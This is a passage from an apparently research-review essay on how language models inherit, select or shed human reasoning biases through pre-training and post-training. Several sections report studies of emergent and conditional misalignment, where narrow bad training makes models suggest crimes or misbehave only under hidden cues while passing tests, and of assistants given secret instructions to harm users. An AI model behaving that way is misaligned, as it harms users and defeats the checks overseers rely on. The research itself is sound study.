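Developers also use voting explicitly, by running a model many times on a problem and taking its most common answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, did this with 64 answers to each of 198 hard science questions. Voting was less likely than a single attempt to give the right answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for one small model and 65.7 percent for another. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for the first model and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for the second, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions. The models were post-trained,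 and each vote combined one model's repeated attempts, so the experiment illustrates how voting affects accuracy but doesn't measure how widely people share an error.

Using different models as voters doesn't guarantee that their errors will be spread across different answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Reasoning before answering may make models agree on wrong answers more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning made models wrong less often but concentrated their remaining errors on fewer answers.

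### Learning from the right people

Proposition 1 assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question. But people tend to write about what they know, so an imitator can beat its sources even at a temperature of 1.

Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer 90 percent of questions correctly in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60 percent. If each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field, a model that samples from that text is right

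0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

of the time. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, as distinct from the removal of scattered errors, which they call skill denoising. They point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a vote can't be relied on to correct them.

They tested both mechanisms on invented facts about fictional people and places. For denoising, they simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A small language model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but at a temperature of 1 it was only about as accurate as the writers. For selection, they gave the writers different specialities. With enough writers who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model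 reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when each writer knew only 1 percent of the facts.

Selection could explain why a model answers the Linda problem correctly, since the people who write about it are disproportionately psychologists and statisticians. A chess model can likewise change whom it imitates. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies a chess model that is told a player's rating. In the positions chosen for the study, the model blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones.

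The same mechanism can also make a model worse than the average person. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that an imitator should answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. The imitator copies the people who write most about a subject, even if they know least about it. Selection also helps less when a problem like the Linda problem appears in a novel or a conversation about a neighbour, because the likely writer has no training in probability.

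A model might also work out an answer that none of the writers in its training data knew. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on simulated writers who each knew one cluster of facts, then asked it questions that required a fact from each of two clusters. It got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. When it wrote down the intermediate step, it got over 60 percent right. A model could similarly combine the conjunction rule from a textbook with a new character sketch to solve a problem that no statistician has discussed. The simulated writers made no errors, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give the answer it worked out rather than a popular wrong one.

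Cunningham gives a reason to doubt that imitation alone would remove human errors. He imagines a model that has found a pattern in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. If the model is asked where Venus will be on a certain date, it should give the astronomers' answer, because that is what people would write. If it has to complete a record of where someone observed Venus on that date, it should use the pattern. Imitation can teach a model something that corrects a shared error, but the model will use it only when the text it is predicting depends on the facts rather than on what people believe.

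Human answers may even contain enough information to correct a shared error without an expert. Prelec and colleagues asked people to predict how others would vote, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. Across 490 questions this rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. For Linda, suppose that the students who commit the fallacy expect 95 percent of people to agree with them, while the others expect 85 percent to commit it. The average prediction is then

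0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.935

Only 85 percent actually commit the error, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it. A model trained on human text could in principle forecast both the votes and the predictions. But minimising log loss doesn't reward answering by this rule, and lowering the temperature selects the most popular answer instead. The model would need some other reason to give the correct answer, such as post-training that favours a persona who answers carefully.

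## How does post-training choose whose judgement is expressed?

Post-training can make a model answer the Linda problem correctly, because developers reward correct answers even when few people give them. The reward might teach the model a better way to solve such problems. Or it might change only the model's estimate of who is answering, so that the model more often writes as a careful person would, which it could already do before post-training.

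### Every answer is a clue to the writer

Marks and colleagues think that post-training works largely by changing the model's estimate of who is answering. They ask what sort of character would give the rewarded answer to a training question, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. In one of their examples, a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38. A writer who uses the old names probably lived in the nineteenth century, when 38 was correct for a time.

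The same reasoning applies to biases. Suppose a base model treats the Assistant's lines as the work of one of two writers. A lay writer, who commits the conjunction fallacy 85 percent of the time, has a weight of 0.7. A careful writer, who commits it 10 percent of the time, has a weight of 0.3. The Assistant's error rate is then

0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.625

Now suppose the rewarded answers, taken together, are 20 times as likely to come from the careful writer as from the lay one. By Bayes' rule, the careful writer's weight becomes

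(20 × 0.3) / (20 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.90

and the error rate falls to

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 0.18

As in the example of undergraduates and textbook authors, only the weights have changed, not the model's picture of the lay writer.

Two correct answers to problems like Linda's are enough evidence to favor the careful writer by more than 20 to 1. The careful writer gets such a problem right 90 percent of the time and the lay writer 15 percent, so each correct answer multiplies the odds by 6, and two multiply them by 36. Answers on other subjects, such as a properly hedged reply to a medical question, also count as evidence if careful people write them more often than others do. On this account, training can shrink a bias that no training example mentions.

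*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* shows that small clues of this kind add up. A finished model gave advice on everyday dilemmas under a hidden instruction, which gave it a secret desire either to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend. Both versions of the instruction told it to behave well. The base model then computed how probable each reply was under a description of each kind of assistant. One bland reply about a lazy teammate was about twice as probable under one description as under the other (a difference of 0.7 in log probability). Five independent replies of that strength would give odds of about 33 to 1. Real replies are less consistent, and some favour the wrong description, but with 30 replies at a time the base model ranked a set from the secretly harmful assistant above a set from the secretly friendly one 88 percent of the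 time.

### Characters that exist before the Assistant

If post-training mainly selects a writer, the base model must already represent a range of characters. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 from 17 points in its pre-training. They used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a trait. To find one, they had the model continue stories about a character, Alex, who in one version was malicious and in the other harmless. They kept only continuations that were coherent and showed the intended trait, and calculated

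persona vector = average activations (malicious) − average activations (harmless)

As expected, adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it wrote made its text more malicious. The vectors for malice worked after only 0.22 percent of pre-training, but the vector for humour barely worked even at the end of pre-training, so characters don't all appear at once.

The vectors from the base model also worked on the finished assistant. An early vector had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but it still steered the finished model towards the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how readily a character appears and doesn't create it. One of their four traits, sycophancy, directly affects judgement, because a sycophantic model agrees with the user whether or not the user is right.

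In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three finished models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other major ones. They then defined the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over the roles.

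Pushing a post-trained model away from the Assistant along this axis made it more likely to adopt another persona. When told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 normally identified itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after the push it gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

To see what the axis meant before post-training, the researchers applied it to two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a spiritual calling. So the Assistant seems to descend from helpful human professionals, with being an AI added later. Emotions show a similar continuity. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read a text's emotional content from a base model's activations as well as from a finished model's, although post-training rearranges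 how the model represents it.

This supports the selection account and suggests which human judgement the Assistant might inherit. Evaluators and analysts are probably less prone to the conjunction fallacy than the average writer. But Lu and colleagues measured roles and harmful replies, not cognitive biases, and consultants can be as loss-averse as other people. Researchers could test this directly by moving a model along the axis and counting its errors at each step on new problems like the Linda problem.

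A model's position on the axis can also change during a conversation. All three models drifted away from the Assistant end over long conversations about the user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature, but stayed there in conversations about programming. The latest user message predicted a model's position well. In the example, the careful writer's weight of 0.90 would therefore be an average over conversations, and the weight might differ between a distressed user who asks whether to take a bet and a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

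### What a wrong answer implies

The most striking evidence for selection is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples goes on to behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of incorrect advice in a single field. A version trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

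The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features, to find out what had changed. They chose the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. The feature that caused the most misbehaviour responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Weakening this "toxic persona" feature made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

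The kind of error in the training data also affected which character the model adopted. Wang and colleagues compared advice that was cartoonishly wrong, such as never seeing a doctor, with advice that was wrong in subtle, technical ways. Models trained on the cartoonish advice showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. That makes sense if the model is inferring a writer, because someone who gives obviously terrible advice is probably joking. Training on wrong answers therefore need not produce a writer who is merely mistaken. The conjunction fallacy is an honest error, but a model trained on thousands of examples of it might write like an ordinary person, a fool or a satirist, and these experiments didn't test that case.

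Models and people can differ in which traits they associate with each other. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, though most people would not infer malice from bad taste in music.

Inoculation prompting, which the paper is named after, changes what a training answer implies about the writer. During training, the trainer adds an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, but still in capitals. Training with an instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three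 datasets.

The two-writer example shows why this could work. Suppose a developer trains the model on an answer that commits the conjunction fallacy. The lay writer gives that answer 85 percent of the time and the careful writer 10 percent, so the careful writer's weight falls from 0.30 to

(0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.05

Now suppose the question includes an instruction to give the answer most students would give. A careful writer who follows it will also give the fallacious answer, perhaps 85 percent of the time. Both writers are then equally likely to give that answer, so the weight stays at 0.30.

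Tan and colleagues explain the effect slightly differently, saying that the instruction makes the answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. Both explanations imply that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. An instruction that mentioned code but not its flaws did nothing to prevent misalignment from flawed code. Neither explanation accounts for Tan and colleagues' finding that inoculated models could still show broad misalignment when told that they write insecure code, and they don't know why this happens.

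### What happens to forecasts of people

A comparison of base and post-trained models by Shapira and colleagues suggests that post-training changes a model's forecasts of other people, although selecting a careful writer for the Assistant's lines should not. The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", and counted how often each kind of model correlated better than its counterpart with people's 10,050 decisions. The table omits pairs in which neither model predicted well or either gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

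| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games, but lost most of the comparisons in the opening round of bargaining. In the one-shot games, the post-trained models' forecasts were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. People's choices in those games were also fairly close to the equilibrium.

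Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measured each model's log loss on the responses. Base models nearly always predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small but have grown. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

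Post-trained models usually spread their probability over fewer answers, which by itself would raise their log loss on varied human behaviour. Binz and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap. If a model had only become more confident, its most likely answer would be the same as before, so it would match people's choices just as often. The post-trained models' most likely answers matched less often, so post-training had also changed which answer the models gave the highest probability.

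For risky choices, Shapira and colleagues found an advantage for post-trained models, while Binz and colleagues found a disadvantage there and in every other domain, but the two studies measured different things. Shapira and colleagues correlated forecasts for single lotteries with the share of people who chose each option. Binz and colleagues scored forecasts of one person's responses over a whole session, given that person's earlier responses. Base models seem to make better use of such a record. In bargaining, the advantage also switched to them once there was a history, and from the second round onwards they won 82 comparisons to the post-trained models' 4.

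Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, suggest why. Like Andreas, they treat a base model as a mixture of possible speakers that the context narrows down. Instruction training aims at a single consistent voice, so it makes the speaker's personality depend very little on the context. They tested seven pairs of models on five collections of conversations. They measured how closely a set of generated messages resembled a set of human ones, with a score of 1 meaning indistinguishable. Large base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three of the collections. Their instruction-trained versions scored well below that, even though the prompt told them that they were simulating the user.

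In one conversation, the simulated user is planning a day out and has several private wishes, including outdoor seating. The helper opens by asking how the user is doing. The human participant and the base model each reply that they are fine. The instruction-trained model also says it is fine, but adds that it is in town for the day and would like somewhere with outdoor seating. Across model families, instruction-trained simulators averaged between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people. One would expect this from a model that treats every description of a person as a list of instructions, though it isn't a cognitive bias.

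### Can a prompt bring the human pattern back?

If post-training had only changed how much weight the model gives each writer, then describing the writer in the prompt should reverse the change. In the two-writer example, the prompt would have to favour the lay writer by 20 to 1 to undo the post-training. A statement that the next answer comes from an ordinary student with no training in probability should favour the lay writer by at least that much.

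The results so far are discouraging. When Shapira and colleagues asked both models in each pair to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons to 3 in bargaining and negotiation, about the same as the 101 to 5 with the usual prompt. Telling the models to be selfish or emotional made little difference. The chat format didn't explain the gap either, since base models still won by five to one when both models read the same plain text.

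These counts are weaker evidence than they look because they record only which model was better, not by how much. A prompt could halve the gap and leave the count unchanged. Binz and colleagues added details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this barely changed the accuracy of the forecasts. It didn't help base models either, so the failure may show only that such details reveal little about how a person will answer the next question.

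A person's earlier answers reveal more, and they allow a harder test of the selection account. Each time someone commits the conjunction fallacy, the odds that they are the lay writer rise by a factor of 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. If post-training has only moved the starting weights, its effect should fade as such answers accumulate:

| Earlier fallacies in the transcript | Base model's forecast of another | Post-trained model's forecast |
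|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 18% |
| One | 81% | 47% |
| Two | 85% | 77% |

After two answers, the models nearly agree. Shapira and colleagues found the reverse in bargaining, where post-trained models predicted people better than base models in the first round but much worse once there was a history. Bargaining differs from the Linda problem, and part of the change probably arises because people play sensibly at first and then start to retaliate. Even so, if post-training had preserved a model's knowledge of how people play and its way of inferring who is playing, the model should have come to predict about as well as its base model in later rounds. Post-training must therefore have changed more than the starting weights the model gives to different kinds of speaker. It may have made the model less responsive to evidence about the speaker, as Kang and colleagues argue, or less accurate about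 how people retaliate.

How the question is asked may also matter. In the experiment with hidden instructions, the base model's probabilities separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The finished model that had written the replies scored 0.36 when the researchers asked it which assistant had written them. Asking the Assistant may therefore not reveal what the underlying system could infer about a writer. This would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o predicted people's gambles better when they asked it about a monkey.

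### Reweighted, hidden or overwritten

Post-training could suppress a human error in several ways, which differ in what it would take to bring the error back.

| What happens to the lay writer | What would bring the error back |
|---|---|
| Training lowers the writer's weight | A description of the writer, or a few of the writer's earlier answers |
| Training hides the writer behind a cue | A prompt that resembles the text in which the model learned the behaviour |
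| Training overwrites the writer | Only further training on human answers |

Hiding is the best documented of these, though the evidence is for bad behaviour, not bias. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful replies and code with security flaws. When flawed code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model behaved well on the usual test questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt also told it to fill in a template that looked like code. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training recipes were for poisonous fish dishes. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

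Training on good examples afterwards had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore a misaligned GPT-4o. Dubiński and colleagues gave misaligned models up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, and the models still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. So a model can pass its tests after very little corrective training and still contain the character the training was supposed to remove. This makes it more plausible that a model could keep a careful character for puzzles and a biased one for casual advice, as Marks and colleagues' example of Alice and Bob suggests.

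Overwriting is harder to establish. Binz and colleagues suggest that, in reasoning tasks, base models capture human heuristics and training for correct answers then overwrites them. Shapira and colleagues disagree. They argue that if post-training had destroyed knowledge of human behaviour, post-trained models should predict people worse everywhere, but they predict people better in one-shot games and lotteries. They conclude that the knowledge survives and that training changes which patterns the model expresses. This evidence rules out general damage but not selective damage. A model could lose its knowledge of how people retaliate and still predict textbook games well, because the correct solution to those games predicts what people do fairly well.

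The two-writer example suggests that some overwriting is likely, at least early on. Training doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It nudges every adjustable number in whatever direction makes the rewarded answer more probable. A correct answer about Linda becomes more probable if the careful writer's weight goes up, but also if the lay writer makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the model stores the logarithm of the odds for each of these quantities as a separate number. The strength of the push on the careful writer's weight is then the weight after seeing the answer minus the weight before:

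0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42

The push on the lay writer's accuracy is the probability that the lay writer gave the correct answer, times that writer's usual error rate:

0.28 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24

So the training that selects the careful writer also teaches the lay writer some probability theory. This push on the lay writer weakens quickly, falling to about 0.02 by the time the careful writer's weight reaches 0.90, because a correct answer then almost certainly came from the careful writer. In this idealised model, training soon has little further effect on the other writers. In real networks the writers share parameters, so a change that makes one more careful can affect the others at any time.

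Other evidence suggests that a model's sense of what people say partly survives post-training. Kang and colleagues got their best results from what they call a tandem model, in which a base model proposes several replies and an instruction-trained model picks one. If the instruction-trained model had lost all sense of what people say, its choices should have made the results worse. But it may have been picking the most coherent reply rather than the most human one. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on data from earlier psychology experiments, and it predicted people better even on tasks outside its training. This shows that later training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, but it doesn't show whether a post-trained model can recover something it has lost.

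Some of the loss may have nothing to do with careful writers. Training a model to process images also made it 0.07 standard deviations worse at predicting people, though such training gives it no obvious reason to become more rational. According to Kang and colleagues, base models reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often than people do, and they also struggle to portray someone who lacks knowledge they have. Post-training therefore can't be the only cause of competence leakage.

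Relearning speed could help distinguish the cases. Researchers could give a small number of real human answers to problems like Linda's to both a post-trained model and a comparable model that had never learned about human error. If the post-trained model recovered the full human pattern after a hundred examples, including differences between students and statisticians that the examples left out, it must already have contained the pattern.

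### Rewards for checkable answers

Developers increasingly train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The reward depends only on whether the result is right, so the model has no example answer to imitate. This stage is the most likely to produce judgement that no writer in the training text had.

Shapira and colleagues quote a formula for what reward training aims at when developers also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point:

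π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β)

Here π₀(x) is the probability of answer x before training, r(x) is its reward, π*(x) is its probability afterwards, and a small β means a weak penalty. The base model has an error rate of 62.5 percent. If correct answers get a reward of 1, fallacious ones get 0, and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4, and the error rate falls to 18 percent. Selecting the careful writer gave the same error rate, so on this one problem nobody could tell the two apart.

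They can be told apart when the reward is stronger. With β = 0.2, the error rate falls to about 1 percent. Selection can't achieve that, because even with all the weight on the careful writer, the Assistant would still err 10 percent of the time. An error rate below that of the best writer a model can portray would therefore show that training had done more than choose among writers. The training might only have taught the model to give its most likely answer every time, which removes scattered mistakes, as in the chess experiments. But if the best available writers share an error and the trained model lacks it, neither selection nor always giving the most likely answer can explain the difference.

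The formula also implies that reward cannot produce an answer that had zero probability before training. In practice this is a weak limit for long solutions, because they can be very unlikely without being impossible. If a model has a 70 percent chance of getting each of 20 steps right, it completes the whole solution less than once in a thousand attempts. Reward can make that solution common, even if nobody has written it and no single writer the model imitates would usually complete it.

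The evidence on how this training affects a model's characters is mixed. Developers post-trained OLMo-3 first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable, and finally with rewards for checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the model became harder to steer towards malice and sycophancy mainly in the second stage, and that the third added little. Binz and colleagues found that reasoning models were slightly further from human behaviour than instruction-following ones. Perhaps rewards for correct results change how a model works out its answers more than they change which character it portrays.

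However, rewards can also select characters. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model received only scores, with no bad examples to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-trained models have some internal representations that don't come from pre-training. They add that researchers may find the inherited ones easier to recognise, which would make selection look more important than it is.

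The judgement developers need to correct the conjunction fallacy already exists in human writing, because statisticians have been getting the Linda problem right for decades. But for loss aversion, a program can check only what a bet is worth, like the betting club's accounts, so rewarding checkable answers doesn't directly train a model out of the usual human attitude to losses. If raters approve of cautious advice, their ratings might even reinforce that attitude, as Bini and colleagues' conjecture about human feedback implies.

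## Do bias-free answers show that a model has stopped imitating humans?

A language model that avoids an error most people make may still be imitating people, because it can copy those who get the answer right, such as the minority of students who solved the Linda problem.

A rough calculation shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that a model has stopped imitating humans. Suppose that on problems like the Linda problem, a model that imitates a typical student is right 15 percent of the time, one that imitates a careful writer 90 percent, and one with its own method 99 percent. A correct answer then favours the model with its own method over the one imitating a student by 6.6 to 1 (0.99 / 0.15), but over the one imitating a careful writer by only 1.1 to 1. Twenty correct answers in a row raise the second ratio to 6.7 to 1, or to only 1.2 to 1 if the model imitating a careful writer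 is right 98 percent of the time.

### Four ways to lose a bias

Post-training may have selected a careful persona. The model then still answers as a person would, though as a better-informed person than most.

The model may instead have reproduced a memorised answer to a famous test, which requires no grasp of probability.

Reward training may have given the model a procedure that it did not learn from any writer. The model could then give the same answers as a statistician without portraying one.

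Finally, the model may follow a norm that no human follows. Suppose it accepts every bet that gains money on average. It would accept a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100, as many economists would. It would also accept a toss that wins $110,000 or loses someone's entire savings of $100,000, because that toss gains $5,000 on average, but hardly any economist would take that bet.

(Averaging over many writers is not a fifth explanation, because it strengthens any error that most of them share.)

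| Explanation | Reworded items | Request to answer as an ordinary person | Base model | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful persona | The bias stays away, unless the wording suggests a less careful writer | Human errors return at roughly human rates | Shows the bias by default, but not in text that a careful writer seems to have written | Those that careful people make |
| Recalled answer | The bias returns | The well-known wrong answer returns, but only on well-known items | Gets the famous item right in text that looks like a textbook | Mostly on unfamiliar items, or where a small change makes the famous answer wrong |
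| New procedure | The bias stays away | Human errors return only if training left the model able to portray them | Makes more errors than the finished model, whoever seems to be writing | Slips that do not lean towards the usual human mistake |
| Inhuman norm | The same unusual pattern appears | Human errors return only if training left the model able to portray them | Lacks the unusual pattern, whoever seems to be writing | Regular errors in directions in which people seldom err |

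Asking a model to answer as an ordinary person is the least decisive of these tests. Post-training seems to change how well a model predicts people, so a model with a careful persona might also fail to reproduce the human errors.

### The errors that disappeared with ChatGPT

The best-known case of a vanishing bias is several model generations old. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave ten OpenAI models 150 problems modelled on the cognitive reflection test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model has to say how many days it took to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30, but the correct answer is 59.

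| Who answered | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting answer even more often than people did. This may be partly because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which can exaggerate an error that most people make.

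Research assistants and a computer program produced new problems for the study, so the models can't have memorised these exact answers. But all 150 problems were variants of three old puzzles, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that has seen 10,000 similar problems may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. On one of the three types, two solved examples raised GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy from 2 to 92 percent. Recall is a less likely explanation for correct answers to the study's 50 trick questions, which were much more varied. They resembled the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which falsely assumes that Moses, rather than Noah, took them. GPT-3-davinci-003 spotted the false assumption 18 percent of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 88 percent.

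OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further for chat, so the change between the two probably came from post-training. But the older model still made these errors after some training on human feedback, so such training doesn't always remove them.

ChatGPT's habit of writing out its reasoning does not fully explain its correct answers either. When Hagendorff and colleagues told the models to give only a short answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent. ChatGPT-4 gave the tempting wrong answer 10 percent of the time, which accounts for most of its mistakes. This is evidence against a wholly new procedure and suggests that the model has a human-like shortcut that it usually overrides.

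The base-model test has been only partly done. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), included BLOOM and LLaMA, two models without assistant training, which gave the tempting answer 56 and 63 percent of the time. The researchers did not put the problems into a text by a careful writer, so we don't know whether these models could already have avoided the errors.

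### Rewording a famous test

The evidence of recall is better for the Linda problem. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on 500 new conjunction problems, showing them one solved example before each. The models did better when the example was the Linda problem than when the researchers rewrote it to be about someone called Bob. The logic was the same in both versions, so the familiar name must have helped.

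The models still had the bias. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage, and the model has to choose whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation organisations. Nearly all the models did better when the researchers replaced the detail that fit the description with an irrelevant one, such as learning the ukulele. People also make this mistake mainly when the extra detail fits the description.

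Translation is another way to reword a test. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* used English, Hebrew and Russian versions of the Wason selection task, a famous puzzle about which evidence could disprove a rule. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat the human comparison group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian, which showed confirmation bias. A general procedure for logic should work in any language, whereas a recalled answer might depend on the language in which the model learned it, so the Russian result is evidence for recall, but weak evidence because it is a single exception.

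Rewording can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to bias. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), average accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 20 percentage points when the wording became indirect. Before blaming lost recall for an error that returns after rewording, a tester should therefore also reword some items that contain no trap and check that accuracy falls less on those. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tests recall directly by giving a model the name of a psychological test and an item's number and checking whether it can reproduce the item.

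### Asking for an ordinary person's answer

Recall can't explain the results of a more recent experiment. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave 473 adults an existing reflection test and a new one for which nobody had published human answers before the models' training data ended. They gave the same tests to models playing 471 people with assigned personalities and levels of reflection. One trick question asks how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people calculate 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt.

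Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on both tests for every persona in all four runs, however unreflective the persona was supposed to be. Fewer than 10 percent of the people tested did. The same personas filled in personality questionnaires much as assigned, so the model wasn't ignoring its instructions.

This looks like a procedure that the model can't switch off, but it may have other causes. Balog and Bakken observe that when a simulated person is too capable, it is hard to tell whether the description of the person was poor, the conversation interfered, or the model can't hold knowledge back.

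Claude Sonnet 5, a later model from the same developer, did make human errors. It gave the tempting answer to about 33 percent of the questions on the older test, the same rate as people after the researchers adjusted for people's familiarity with the test. On the new test, it gave the tempting answer 26 percent of the time, while people gave it 41 percent of the time. So Sonnet 5 could portray errors that Sonnet 4.6 never made, though the two models also ran with different reasoning settings.

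Even then, the simulated population didn't look like a human one. On the new four-question test, 69 percent of people got between one and three questions right. In the runs with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, only 7 to 35 percent of the personas did. About half or more got full marks, and most of the others got one question right or none. These models seem to portray people who either see through every trick or fall for nearly all of them.

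Bini and colleagues tried a milder request with their twelve older models. Asking the models to think like a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9 percentage points and had no significant effect on belief questions. Asking them to think like a rational investor raised the share by 4.3 points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. These effects are smaller than one might expect if a careful persona fully explained the bias-free answers, but the retail-investor request may have been too weak, since a retail investor need not be a bad reasoner.

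### Rational beliefs, human preferences

Another clue is that the larger models tested by Bini and colleagues tended to be rational about beliefs but human-like in their preferences.

In one preference question, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second version, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second.

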